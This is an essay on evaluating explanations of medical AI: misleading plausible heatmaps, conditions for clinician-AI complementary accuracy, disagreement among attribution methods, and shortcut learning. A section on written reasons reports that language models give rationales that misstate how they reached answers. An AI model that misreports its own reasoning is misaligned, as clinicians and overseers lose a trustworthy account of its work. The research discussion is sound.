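Suppose a model grades 1,000 tumours and gets 150 wrong. Method A produces a plausible heatmap 50% of the time and Method B 90% of the time, whether or not the prediction is right. A developer who requires plausibility will choose B. The model makes the same 150 errors, but the number that come with a plausible heatmap rises from 75 to 135.

Jin and colleagues call a plausible explanation of a wrong prediction "misleading". Such an explanation gives the clinician an apparent reason to accept the error. Jin, Zheng and Hamarneh (2025), in *Making Power Explicable in AI*, recall that they first noticed the problem when a neurosurgeon said he was satisfied with an explanation and could trust the prediction, which was wrong. They compare explanation methods to auditors, whose job includes finding faults, so rewarding a method for plausible explanations is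 like rewarding an auditor for favourable reports.

Jin and colleagues looked for this effect in the 16 heatmap methods from their glioma evaluation, using 370 predictions by five similarly trained models. Methods with higher average plausibility also produced a higher percentage of misleading explanations, and the correlation was high. However, this result follows almost directly from how they defined "misleading". They counted an explanation as misleading if its plausibility exceeded, by a set margin, the probability that the model gave to the correct grade. Every method explained the same predictions, so only the plausibility could vary between methods, and raising it would be expected to push more wrong predictions over the margin.

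The 16 methods also differed in faithfulness. Among the five with similar, relatively high faithfulness, the more plausible methods again tended to mislead more often, but five methods were too few for a statistical test.

High average plausibility doesn't necessarily cause harm. Suppose method C gives a plausible heatmap for 98% of the correct predictions (833) and 44% of the wrong ones (66). About 90% of its heatmaps are then plausible, the same as for method B. But C produces only 66 misleading explanations, compared with 135 for B, and fewer even than A. The average score can't distinguish B from C because it doesn't show whether the plausible heatmaps accompany correct or wrong predictions.

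### Trust

Clinicians seem to accept a prediction more readily when its explanation looks right. In a study of 35 neurosurgeons that Jin and colleagues reanalysed, explanations received an average plausibility rating of 6.45 out of 10 when the doctor's final grade agreed with the AI and 3.82 when it did not. Defenders of the requirement can argue that if a model is more accurate than its users, persuading them to accept its answers will help patients.

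Jin and colleagues distinguish local trust, which is trust in a single prediction, from global trust, which is trust in the whole system. They expect plausible explanations to raise local trust but eventually damage global trust, because a doctor who discovers that a convincing explanation accompanied a serious error will question all the other explanations. They draw on theories of how trust between people develops and breaks down. Their data cover only doctors' agreement with single predictions, so the predicted decline in global trust remains untested.

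They also have an ethical objection that does not depend on that forecast. A doctor who trusts a system partly because of its misleading explanations has been deceived about the grounds for that trust, even if the system is usually right. *Rubrik's Cube* (2025), which proposes a rubric for grading explanations in general, similarly notes that rewarding plausibility might encourage deception. It quotes a later definition by Jacovi and Goldberg, under which a plausible explanation is convincing "regardless of whether the model was correct". Its rubric still lets graders mark down an explanation if they find the evidence implausible.

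The argument from better accuracy is harder to dismiss. If doctors alone are right 80% of the time and the model 85%, deferring to the model would mean five fewer wrong answers per hundred patients. But using plausible heatmaps to persuade doctors to defer can at best raise their accuracy to the model's. A hospital that wanted only this gain could let the model decide, without the heatmaps or the deception. If doctors are to stay involved, explanations have to help them notice when the model is wrong.

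### Checking a prediction

Complementary performance, in which a clinician with AI does better than either the clinician or the AI alone, has been hard to find. Bansal, Wu and colleagues observed in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that in earlier studies, explanations had improved a team's accuracy only where the AI alone beat both the human and the best team. Jin and colleagues report that in the neurosurgical study, AI predictions raised the doctors' accuracy to about the model's, and explanations added no improvement beyond that.

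Two theorems from Jin and colleagues help explain such results. Both describe a clinician who sees the AI's answer and explanation, then either accepts the answer or rejects it and decides alone. The more plausible the explanation, the more likely the clinician is to accept the answer.

The impossibility theorem states that if plausibility is independent of whether the AI is correct, the team can't achieve complementary performance. Let $a$ be the AI's accuracy, $h$ the clinician's accuracy and $r$ the share of AI answers that the clinician accepts. The team's accuracy is then

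$$T = ra + (1-r)h$$

This is a weighted average of the two accuracies, so it can never exceed the higher one. Suppose the AI's accuracy is 0.85 and the clinician's is 0.80. If the clinician accepts 70% of the AI's answers regardless of whether they are correct, the team's accuracy is 0.7 × 0.85 + 0.3 × 0.80 = 0.835, which is better than the clinician's but worse than the AI's. The team can reach at most 0.85, when the clinician accepts every answer.

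The companion theorem gives the conditions under which the team can beat both. It replaces the single acceptance rate with two: $p_c$ is the share of correct AI answers that the clinician accepts, and $p_w$ is the share of wrong ones. If the clinician is equally accurate on the cases the AI gets right and wrong, the team's accuracy is

$$T = a\,p_c + \bigl[a(1-p_c) + (1-a)(1-p_w)\bigr]h$$

Suppose the clinician accepts 95% of the AI's correct answers and 40% of its wrong ones. In 1,000 cases the AI is right in 850, and the clinician accepts 807.5 of those answers on average. The clinician rejects the other 42.5 along with 90 of the 150 wrong answers, and gets 80% of these 132.5 cases right, which adds 106. The total is 913.5 correct decisions, an accuracy of about 91%.

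The team beats the AI if the clinician corrects more errors than they introduce:

$$h(1-a)(1-p_w) > a(1-h)(1-p_c)$$

The left side is the share of cases in which the clinician rejects a wrong answer and gets the case right. The right side is the share in which the clinician rejects a correct answer and gets the case wrong. In the example these are 72 and 8.5 cases per 1,000, and the difference of 63.5 is the team's gain over the AI's 850. To beat the clinician working alone, the team must also satisfy

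$$a(1-h)p_c > h(1-a)p_w$$

so that accepting the AI's answers fixes more of the clinician's errors than it causes.

These conditions are less demanding than they may look. If the clinician accepts 40% of the AI's wrong answers, the team beats the AI as long as the clinician accepts more than about 58% of its correct ones. If the AI and the clinician are equally accurate, the clinician only needs to accept correct answers more often than wrong ones. Jin and colleagues' simulations show that complementary performance becomes easier to reach as the two accuracies get closer, and that it's possible whether the AI is better or worse than the human.

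The result of 0.91 assumes that the clinician's errors are independent of the AI's, so the clinician does no worse on the cases the AI gets wrong. In practice, an unusual tumour may be difficult for both. Suppose the clinician's overall accuracy is still 0.80, but they are right in only half of the cases the AI gets wrong. With the same acceptance rates, the team's accuracy falls to about 0.89. The calculation also assumes that a clinician who rejects the AI's answer decides as if they had never seen it.

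Both theorems make acceptance depend on plausibility, which is a weak point in the argument because clinicians also read the case themselves. Suppose there are only two possible grades and no explanation, with the same accuracies and independent errors. In 1,000 cases, the clinician and the AI will both be right in 680 and both wrong in 30. They will disagree in the other 290, of which the AI is right in 170 and the clinician in 120. Now suppose the clinician keeps their own answer only when they feel sure of it, and otherwise accepts the AI's. If they feel sure in 90 of the 120 disagreements where they are right and 30 of the 170 where they are wrong, the team gets 680 + 90 + (170 − 30) = 910 cases right. That is an accuracy of 0.91, compared with 0.85 for the AI alone.

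In this example, the clinician uses their own confidence, rather than an explanation, to judge when the AI is likely to be wrong. The impossibility theorem is still correct, but it applies only if the clinician has no other useful sign of when the AI is wrong. In 2025, Jin and colleagues went further and reported a proof that a team assisted by a black-box AI, one that gives predictions without explanations, can never achieve complementary accuracy. The example shows that this can't hold for every team, but it does hold when clinicians' decisions to accept or reject the AI's answers are unrelated to whether those answers are right.

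Relying on one's own confidence has risks too. In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg study fixed rules for turning the probabilities given by people and algorithms into a yes-or-no decision. They assume that each party's probabilities are calibrated, so that events it calls 80% likely happen 80% of the time. Even then, unless a rule almost always defers to the same party, it will do worse than the least accurate party in some situations. A rule such as "follow whoever is more confident" may therefore work well in one clinic and badly in another.

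Jin and colleagues acknowledge that their model, in which doctors either accept or reject the AI's answer, is simple. Real doctors may instead treat the answer as one more opinion and give it more or less weight. The theorems show that plausibility can't help a clinician catch the AI's errors if explanations are just as plausible when the AI is wrong, but they don't show that plausible explanations are useless to doctors who weigh the AI's answer this way.

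### Plausibility as a signal of correctness

Jin and colleagues therefore propose to score a method by whether its explanations are more plausible for correct predictions than for wrong ones. For each case, the researcher measures the explanation's plausibility and the probability the model assigned to the correct answer. The score is the correlation between the two. A method that always highlights the tumour would have perfect average plausibility but earn no credit, because its heatmaps would be equally plausible for every prediction.

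On the brain tumour task, the 16 methods showed correlations of around 0.3 to 0.4. Jin and colleagues call these low to moderate and doubt that the methods help doctors verify predictions. Their other results are not entirely consistent. In the first glioma evaluation, most methods scored significantly differently on correct and incorrect predictions, but a later evaluation, cited in the critique, found no significant difference on either the brain or the knee task. Plausibility was therefore at best a weak signal of whether a prediction was correct.

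In the theorem's simplified setting, though, even a weak signal would be useful. Suppose explanations look plausible for 80% of correct predictions and 40% of wrong ones. With an AI accuracy of 0.85, the correlation between looking plausible and being correct is about 0.33. If a clinician with an accuracy of 0.80 accepts the AI's prediction whenever its explanation looks plausible and otherwise decides alone, and errors are independent, the team reaches about 0.89. This is only an illustration, because the measured correlations come from continuous scores rather than yes-or-no judgements. But it suggests that the size of the correlation alone doesn't explain the failure in the neurosurgical study. The doctors may not have perceived plausibility as the computer measured it, or may not have acted on it.

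This way of scoring methods suits faithful methods only if the model relies on implausible inputs when it is wrong. A model may instead rely on the right part of the tumour and still make a wrong prediction. A faithful heatmap would then look plausible despite the error, and the method would score lower for reporting accurately. A developer who trained a method to score well might produce heatmaps that turn vague whenever the model is uncertain. These would help users catch errors, but a confidence figure beside the prediction might do the same. Jin and colleagues note this overlap and suggest studying whether a combined display would be easier to use than a separate confidence figure. They therefore keep faithfulness as a minimum requirement, alongside control of the number of misleading explanations.

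They also suggest telling users how often explanations are misleading, just as users should know how often the model is wrong. A display could also show the second most likely diagnosis with its own explanation. A doctor who sees convincing heatmaps for both diagnoses would have reason to look again.

These proposals leave a smaller role for agreement with experts. Clinicians have to be able to understand an explanation, which is a reason to test whether they can describe what it shows, but not to prefer the method whose heatmaps most often match an expert's outline. Measuring agreement case by case can help show which predictions to review, if the developer has first checked that agreement is higher when the model is right.

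### Validation instead of explanation

All of this assumes that explanations are worth having. Some people argue instead that if a medical tool works in proper tests, nobody needs to know how it works. The philosopher Alex John London defended a position of this kind in a 2019 article on accuracy and explainability in black-box medical decisions. *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025) sets out the argument in order to answer it. Doctors prescribe some drugs whose mechanism nobody knows, because trials have shown that they work. On this view, hospitals should likewise rely on randomised trials to decide whether to use a model, and insisting on an explanation could lead them to choose a simpler, less accurate model.

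If this view is right, agreement with experts hardly matters, because experts don't need to approve of an accurate model's reasons. The neurosurgical study could support this view, since if doctors using AI do no better than the AI alone, the doctors seem to add nothing. Jin and colleagues reply that accuracy in a controlled experiment may not carry over to practice, just as a drug that works in mice may not work in patients. They also doubt that one accuracy figure can capture open-ended clinical work.

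Cinà and colleagues accept that explanations can't replace trials, but argue that medical models can have both. They say developers should test every model thoroughly, while the need for an explanation depends on what the model does. Software that speeds up the reconstruction of a scan may not need one, but a tool that predicts complications may need one so that clinicians can evaluate the reasons for the risk. They also question the comparison with drugs, noting that only specialists may operate radiography machines because hospitals want operators who understand how the equipment can fail. They answer the concern that explainable models are less accurate with a stroke prediction model that is as easy to read as a conventional clinical score and as accurate as the best machine-learning methods.

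Ghassemi and colleagues (2021) make a more limited criticism, which Cinà and colleagues also discuss. They accept that explanations can be useful for studying a model's general behaviour, but argue that they aren't useful for judging a prediction about one patient. Users often can't tell whether such an explanation is sensible, so they fall back on intuition. If a heatmap highlights a kidney, the doctor doesn't know whether the model recognised the kidney or responded to something else in the same place.

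Cinà and colleagues agree about images but think the criticism is weaker for patient records. Unlike a highlighted pixel, body mass index and blood glucose are meaningful on their own. If an explanation lists them as the reasons for a high-risk prediction, a clinician can consider whether they make sense for this patient. If it shows that the model treated a worrying laboratory result as harmless, the clinician may have good reason to reject the prediction. This argument supports using expert judgement to assess individual explanations, but it doesn't make agreement with experts the standard for choosing a method.

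*Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) partly reconciles the two sides. It draws on computational reliabilism, the view that people are justified in believing a computer's output if it comes from a process that is reliably right. Here, the process is the clinician and the AI working together. A record of complementary performance, in which the team is more accurate than either member alone, is one piece of evidence that the process is reliable. The paper warns against making complementary performance the only goal, since it measures relative accuracy after the fact and doesn't account for the size of the gain or the resources needed to achieve it. For example, a team may not be worth using if it is half a percentage point more accurate than either member but takes twice as long over each scan.

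Cinà and colleagues suggest that developers could also use explanations before any trial begins, to discard clinically implausible models and spend trial money on the rest. Their reason is that trials are slow and expensive, often enrol unrepresentative patients and can soon be out of date. This screening does require agreement with experts, but of the model rather than the explanation method. It makes sense if a faithful explanation shows that a model depends on something that can't generalise, such as the brand of scanner. It is riskier if the model depends on something clinicians merely did not expect, because discarding the model also prevents the trial that could have shown the clinicians to be wrong.

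## What a divergence can mean, and how to tell the causes apart

Before a hospital discards a model for relying on an unexpected input, it needs to know why the input appears in the explanation. Suppose a model warns of deterioration in ward patients, and its explanation ranks how often staff recorded a patient's vital signs as more important than the vital signs themselves. A doctor objects to this ranking, which has four possible causes.

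The explanation may be inaccurate, because explanation methods only estimate how much a model relies on each input. The model might depend mainly on oxygen saturation and barely use the count.

The count of vital-sign readings may be a shortcut, an input that predicts the label in the training data for reasons unrelated to the disease but fails elsewhere. Training rewards a model for using anything that reduces its errors on past cases. Suppose two hospitals supplied the data, and the one with sicker patients happened to record vital signs every hour. A high count then shows which hospital a patient was in, and the model will give false alarms at a third hospital that records every patient's vital signs hourly.

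The count of nurses' checks may be a substitute input, which the model uses in place of the respiratory rate, the correlated input a doctor would name. Nurses check a patient more often when the patient's breathing looks laboured, so the count rises with the respiratory rate. If the two inputs predict equally well, training does not favour the doctor's choice.

Or the count may carry a real signal that experts do not use. It might predict deterioration even in patients with normal vital signs whose nurses and doctors had no concerns.

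Shortcuts and substitutes both work through correlation, but differ in whether the correlation holds in other settings. Worried nurses probably check patients more often in most hospitals, but not on a ward where a monitor takes the readings automatically. The causes can also occur together, for example when an explanation exaggerates the model's use of a real shortcut.

*Which Modality Decides?* (2026) demonstrates the shortcut mechanism under controlled conditions, using a model that classifies chest X-rays with accompanying text. The text dominated in 71.7% of cases. When the researchers planted a marker for the hospital in the image, the image dominated in 77.7%. Their method flags predictions with an unusual balance between image and text. It caught every image shortcut they evaluated and 73.8% of the text shortcuts, with no false alarms, although the test groups were very small. A shortcut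 that affects most of a hospital's patients would be harder to catch this way, because relying on it would be the model's usual behaviour.

### When the explanation misreports the model

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two tests of whether a heatmap depends on what the model has learned. The first test replaces the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, with random ones and checks whether the heatmap changes. The second makes the same check after training a new model on the same images with their labels shuffled. This model can memorise the shuffled labels but can only guess on new images. If a heatmap looks the same after a model is retrained on CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses, it can't have shown how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

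Plain gradients and GradCAM passed both tests. Guided BackProp failed. Its heatmaps hardly changed as random weights replaced the learned ones. Integrated Gradients and InputXGradient gave mixed results. Random weights scrambled the signs of their scores, but the outline of a bird in one test photograph stayed visible, so a viewer could easily have missed the change. Adebayo and colleagues also ran an edge detector, which traces outlines without a trained model, and its pictures looked strikingly like some of the heatmaps.

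This may help explain why Guided BackProp did well for faithfulness on the synthetic scans in Jin and colleagues' glioma evaluation. The model relied on tumour shape on those scans, so a method that traces edges would highlight roughly the right place whatever the model was doing. Edge tracing doesn't obviously explain why Guided BackProp also matched the model's ranking of the MRI sequences well. GradCAM, which passes the sanity checks, did very badly on the same scans. Passing shows that a heatmap depends on the model, but it may still describe the model badly.

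The outcome of a sanity check also depends on how the researcher randomises the weights, according to *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021). In that study, every method that does not modify the gradients responded to random weights.

Another reason for doubt is that explanation methods often disagree about the same prediction. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists from technology and finance companies, and 21 said they had often encountered such disagreements. In a separate online study with 24 data scientists, 86% of responses either relied on an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or showed that the participant did not know what to do.

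Two methods can disagree without either making a mistake. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, point out that every method has to define what it means for an input to be absent, and the definitions differ. SHAP, for example, has two common versions. Let $f$ be the model, $x_S$ the patient's values for the inputs that are present, and $X_{\bar S}$ the values of the absent ones. The model's expected output is then either

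$$v_{\text{int}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\bigr] \quad\text{or}\quad v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\mid X_S = x_S\bigr]$$

The version on the left fills in the absent inputs with values from any patient, while the version on the right uses only values that are consistent with the known inputs.

Suppose a model uses respiratory rate and ignores oxygen saturation. If an explanation method fills in absent inputs without regard to the known ones, saturation gets a score of zero. If it fills them in with values that are likely given the known inputs, saturation gets some credit, because a low saturation makes a high respiratory rate more likely. A clinician who sees saturation on the list may then wrongly conclude that the model relies on it. The two definitions of absence generally agree only when the inputs are independent, and vital signs are correlated. A disagreement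 between methods is therefore better evidence of an error when both define absence in the same way.

*Elucidating Discrepancy in Explanations of Predictive Models Developed using EMR* (Brankovic, Huang and colleagues, 2023) compares the coefficients of a regression model with SHAP scores and with Deep Taylor Decomposition, a method for explaining neural networks. The models used electronic records from two Queensland hospitals to predict whether a child would be readmitted within 30 days and whether adult inpatients would deteriorate. Agreement between the three methods was generally poor to moderate. For readmission, all three ranked the number of previous inpatient stays first. For deterioration, the regression coefficients and SHAP ranked length of stay first, while Deep Taylor Decomposition ranked level of consciousness first. The number of recorded vital signs came fourth in two of the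 rankings.

The team gave three clinical reasons for the discrepancies: missing information, inputs that depend on one another, and errors in the records. They also noted that training only minimises prediction error, so a model may miss associations that clinicians care about. But the three lists came from different kinds of model as well as different explanation methods, so the comparison can't show how much of the disagreement was due to the methods.

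### Written reasons and missing tests

A language model's written explanation of how it reached an answer can also be wrong. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers traced the internal features that Claude 3.5 Haiku used to add 36 and 59. The model combined a kind of lookup table for approximate sums with features that calculated the addition. When asked for its method, it described adding digit by digit and carrying the one, without mentioning the lookup.

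Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, tested whether the clinical concepts that language models cite for an answer affect that answer. They gave six models 150 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam and asked each model to name the concepts behind its answer, then removed one concept at a time from the question and asked again. In a question about a newborn, one model kept its answer when they removed the facial abnormalities but changed it when they removed the heart defect. Overall, removing a cited concept changed the answer only 23.3% of the time, with a rate of 21% for correct answers and 40% for incorrect ones. Bolla and colleagues take this difference as a sign that models reach correct answers by shortcuts and justify them afterwards.

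There are less worrying explanations. An easy question may contain several clues to the same diagnosis, so a model can use all of them and still answer correctly when one is removed. Bolla and colleagues acknowledge that such redundant clues can make the score too low. The score can also be too high if the models' answers are unstable. When the researchers repeated a question without removing anything, the models' average consistency ranged from 73% to 96%. If answers varied as much in the ablation test, some would have changed by chance, especially on questions that were harder for the models. The result shows that a cited concept is often unnecessary for the answer, but not that the model ignored it. A changed answer doesn't prove that the rationale is faithful either, as *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) points out. The concept may matter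 for a different reason from the one given.

An explanation can even assign importance to a test the patient never had. *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (Kamalov, 2026) used complete records from 307 people with mild cognitive impairment to predict who would develop Alzheimer's dementia within 36 months. The study hid up to four expensive kinds of test result, such as brain scans for amyloid protein, and tried five ways of handling the gaps. The hidden tests received between 12% and 23% of the total importance, and between 28% and 45% when all four were hidden.

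These scores may be faithful to the model in a narrow sense. If software fills in a missing scan with the average result, the model can rely on that average, and the importance score will reflect that. But a doctor who sees "amyloid scan" on the list will think the patient's own scan influenced the prediction. Language models that turned the scores into reports added more errors. Without special instructions, the openly available ones mentioned only 48% of the missing tests. Telling them which tests were missing raised this to 88%, but their statements about whether a missing test would change the prediction were still usually wrong. Kamalov could check those statements by restoring the hidden result and running the model again.

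### Equally accurate models that rely on different inputs

A divergence may also reflect which of several good models a developer happened to choose. In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana (2026) trained four models built from decision trees and one linear model on each of 24 datasets, only some of them medical, and compared their SHAP rankings of the inputs for cases where all five models made the same yes-or-no prediction. The rank correlation was below 0.5 in 35.4% of the comparisons, and at least one of the top three inputs differed in 76.8%.

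Tree models agreed more closely with each other (average correlation 0.68) than with the linear model (0.42). A linear model adds up the separate contributions of its inputs, while a tree can learn that one input matters only in combination with another. For example, if low blood pressure is dangerous mainly in patients with a fever, a tree can represent this directly, but a linear model has to approximate it.

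Thackshanaramana regards a follow-up experiment as his main evidence. When he retrained one type of tree model with different random seeds, the rankings were identical, while tree and linear models still differed. But he used default settings in the main study, and with those settings, training this type of model involves no randomness. If he also used them in the follow-up, the retrained models were copies of the same model, and their perfect agreement shows little. The five models in the main study also weren't fully equivalent. Their average accuracy ranged from 79% to 83%, and two models can give the same yes-or-no answer with very different probabilities.

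If several models predict equally well from different inputs, no single ranking of those inputs is right for the task. Each explanation can be faithful to its own model, and the clinician's ranking may be another workable way to use the same information. A developer can check for this by training several models and averaging the rank correlations between their explanations for each patient. When four models had an average above 0.7, a fifth model agreed with them 89% of the time, compared with 34% when the average was below 0.5. An unexpected input that ranks high in every model probably reflects a pattern in the data, but it could still be a shortcut, because all the models learned from the same records.

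### Two inputs with the same information

Creatinine is a waste product that the kidneys clear from the blood, and laboratories use its level to estimate kidney function. Suppose a model receives both the creatinine level and the estimate, and they carry exactly the same information. Having either or both adds 0.30 to the model's performance. Recent surgery, an unrelated input, adds 0.20.

Creatinine adds 0.30 when it is added before the kidney estimate and nothing when it is added after, so its Shapley score, the average over all orders, is 0.15. The estimate also scores 0.15. Recent surgery always adds 0.20, so it ranks first, although kidney function matters more, with a combined score of 0.30. A doctor who expected kidney function to rank first will see a divergence that doesn't come from an error in the model.

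Removing one input at a time makes both kidney measurements look unimportant. Retraining without creatinine doesn't reduce performance, because the model still has the kidney function estimate, and retraining without the estimate doesn't reduce it either. Removing both reduces performance by 0.30. The developer can avoid this problem by treating the two measurements as one input, which then scores 0.30 on both measures.

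Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, describe this distortion mathematically. In a linear model, where the prediction is a weighted sum of the inputs, the increase in squared error from leaving out input $X_1$ is

$$\psi_1 = \beta_1^2\;\mathbb{E}\bigl[(X_1 - \nu_1)^2\bigr]$$

where $\beta_1$ is the weight on $X_1$ and $\nu_1$ is the best prediction of $X_1$ from the other inputs. If the others predict $X_1$ perfectly, the second factor is zero and so is the importance, however large the weight. Shapley scores shrink too, because identical copies share the credit. Ten copies of the kidney measurement would score 0.03 each. The distortion can also run the other way, giving a high score to an input with no weight at all because it is correlated with inputs that have some.

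More data of the same kind would not show which kidney measurement matters. *Decorrelated Variable Importance* (2021) calls estimating the importance of one variable among perfectly correlated ones an impossible task, since no two patients in the data differ in one measurement but not the other. A particular trained model may still rely entirely on the estimate, in which case masking the estimate would change its output a great deal and masking creatinine would not change it at all.

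### Importance to the model and causes in the patient

CHAI warns that clinicians may wrongly assume an input causes the illness because the model relies heavily on it. If a high number of vital-sign recordings raises the predicted risk, a ward could lower the prediction by telling nurses to check patients less often. This would not make patients safer, and it would put some in more danger.

Scores can also mislead when every input is a cause of the outcome. *MinShap* (2026) uses an example in which one input influences a second, the second influences a third, and the third influences the outcome, with random variation added at each step. Raising any of the three by one unit raises the outcome by one unit on average, so in that sense their causal effects are equal. But their Shapley scores are about 0.33, 0.83 and 1.83. The first input scores lowest because the third already contains most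 of what the first can contribute to the prediction. The first might still be the best place for a doctor to intervene.

*Predictive and Causal Implications of using Shapley Value for Model Interpretation* (2020) shows that an input that adds nothing once the others are known can even score higher than the inputs that make it redundant. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) argue in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* that fixing such problems requires causal reasoning, which means making assumptions about how the inputs affect one another. The model's predictions alone can't supply those assumptions.

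### Five tests for a divergence

The tests below run roughly from the cheapest to the most expensive.

| Test | Result | Cause it makes less likely |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat with another explanation method | The input ranks high again | Misreporting, but only slightly |
| Ablation | Masking the input changes the output | Misreporting |
| Retraining without the input | Accuracy falls | Substitute input |
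| Retraining without the input | Accuracy holds | New signal |
| External validation | Accuracy holds at other hospitals | Shortcut |
| Prospective study | The input improves on clinicians' own forecasts for new patients | Substitute input, and shortcuts that depend on old records |

Agreement between two explanation methods is weak evidence if they do almost the same calculation. Adebayo and colleagues note that DeepLift and InputXGradient are mathematically equivalent for some neural networks, so using both on those networks adds no evidence. Even if two unrelated methods agree, the input they highlight could be a shortcut, a substitute or a new signal.

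Ablation tests the model directly, but it can miss an input that has a close substitute, as with creatinine. Masking correlated inputs together as well as separately reduces this risk. Ablation can also exaggerate reliance, because a scan with a blank patch is unlike the scans the model was trained on, and the output may change for that reason alone. Hooker and colleagues addressed this in 2019 by removing the supposedly important parts of images and then retraining the model. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) reports that, on this test, many popular explanation methods did no better than choosing parts at random.

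Retraining a model without an input shows whether other inputs can replace it, but not what the original model used, because retraining produces a new model. If accuracy falls, the input carried information that the others lacked. This makes it less likely that the input was standing in for the one an expert would name, provided the model had both. The input could still be a shortcut, because removing a shortcut also lowers accuracy on patients from the training hospital. Testing both models at another hospital helps to distinguish a shortcut from a real signal. Removing a shortcut should lower accuracy little there, or even raise it, while removing a real signal should still lower it.

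External validation tests the whole model on patients from hospitals or periods that the developer did not use to build it. A model that relies on a shortcut can still pass if the new hospital has the same practices as the old one, and a sound model can fail if the new patients are very different. Good results provide almost no evidence about misreporting, since a model can work well everywhere while its explanation is wrong.

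In a prospective study, researchers write down the prediction before the outcome is known and then follow the patients. This rules out inputs that staff entered into the record only after they had recognised the illness. If clinicians record their own forecasts before seeing the model's, the study can also show whether the input adds to what they already know. For example, the number of vital-sign recordings might look like a new predictor in a database, yet add nothing to the forecast of a nurse who made the extra checks because the patient looked unwell. Even a successful prospective study doesn't show that the input causes the illness. Showing that usually requires a trial that changes the input.

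### How far the tests can move the probabilities

Suppose a hospital investigates an unexpected input and initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the explanation is wrong about the model, 30% that the input is a shortcut, 15% that it is a substitute and 5% that it is a new signal. All the numbers in this example are invented, and for simplicity we assume that exactly one of these possibilities is true. The model passes external validation if its accuracy holds at other hospitals, and it passes ablation if masking the input changes the output.

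After each pass, the hospital multiplies the probability of each cause by the chance of passing if that cause is true, then divides by the total so that the probabilities add up to one. For a new signal, external validation gives

$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.9}{0.50 \times 0.9 + 0.30 \times 0.2 + 0.15 \times 0.8 + 0.05 \times 0.9} = \frac{0.045}{0.675} \approx 0.07$$

| Cause | At the start | Chance of passing external validation | After external validation | Chance of passing ablation | After both |
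|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misreporting | 50% | 0.9 | 67% | 0.1 | 21% |
| Shortcut | 30% | 0.2 | 9% | 0.9 | 26% |
| Substitute input | 15% | 0.8 | 18% | 0.6 | 34% |
| New signal | 5% | 0.9 | 7% | 0.9 | 19% |

Passing external validation barely raises the probability of a new signal, because a good model with an explanation that misreports its inputs passes just as easily. Ablation then makes misreporting much less likely by confirming that the model uses the input. The probability of a new signal rises to about 19%, and the probability of a shortcut rises again from 9% to 26%. A substitute input is now the most likely cause.

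The calculation assumes that the two results are independent once the cause is known. But a model that relies heavily on a shortcut may be especially likely both to pass ablation and to fail at another hospital. If the chance that a shortcut passes both tests is 0.10 instead of 0.18, the probability of a new signal when a model passes both is about 22%.

Retraining the model without the input could change this probability much more. Suppose accuracy at the other hospitals would fall with a probability of 0.8 if the input is a new signal and 0.1 under each of the other causes. If accuracy does fall, and this result is also independent of the others, the probability of a new signal rises from 19% to about 65%. A prospective study might then be worth its cost, despite a roughly one in three chance that the experts had missed nothing.

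## Divergence that exposes a model's errors

In the mid-1990s, a large research project tested whether machine learning could predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. One model was a list of rules that people could read. According to one rule, patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia than other patients.

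*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains that the rule described a real pattern in the data. Hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to admit might have sent asthmatic patients home without the treatment that had lowered their death rate.

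The most accurate models in the project were neural networks. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. AUC is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who has the outcome than to one who does not, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The researchers assumed that the networks had learned the asthma pattern too, and knew ways to correct it. But they couldn't inspect the networks for similar patterns. For example, if pregnant women had also received aggressive treatment, the networks might have learned a falsely low risk for them. The researchers chose logistic regression instead. It had also learned that asthma was protective, but they could correct that by changing a single number.

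When Caruana and colleagues trained a newer kind of readable model on the project's data for 14,199 patients, the asthma pattern reappeared. The model also rated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain as protective, and the team suspected the same cause. Ordinary accuracy tests would not have exposed the problem, because the test patients had received the same kind of care as the training patients, so treating asthma as protective would have made the predictions more accurate. The same might be true at other hospitals that send asthmatic patients to intensive care.

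### Models that recognise the hospital

In the pneumonia project, people found the fault by reading the model. That isn't possible for a chest X-ray model with millions of parameters. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) found a fault in one by testing it at another hospital. For *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, they collected 158,323 X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and a network of hospitals in Indiana. About 34% of the Mount Sinai images were labeled as pneumonia, compared with about 1% at each of the other two.

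A model trained on X-rays from Mount Sinai and NIH reached an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from those two hospitals, but only 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. Its AUC was also lower within each hospital, at 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for NIH, so much of the 0.931 came from telling the two hospitals apart. Ranking patients by hospital alone, without using the X-rays, gave an AUC of 0.861.

Zech and colleagues then varied the pneumonia rate among training patients from Mount Sinai and NIH, keeping everything else as similar as they could. When the rate was 5% at both hospitals, the model's AUC was 0.739 on new images from those hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on new images from those hospitals but fell to 0.641 on the Indiana images. The Indiana data included only 39 pneumonia cases, so the AUCs there are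 imprecise, but the pattern is what one would expect if the model used the hospital an image came from as a shortcut for predicting pneumonia.

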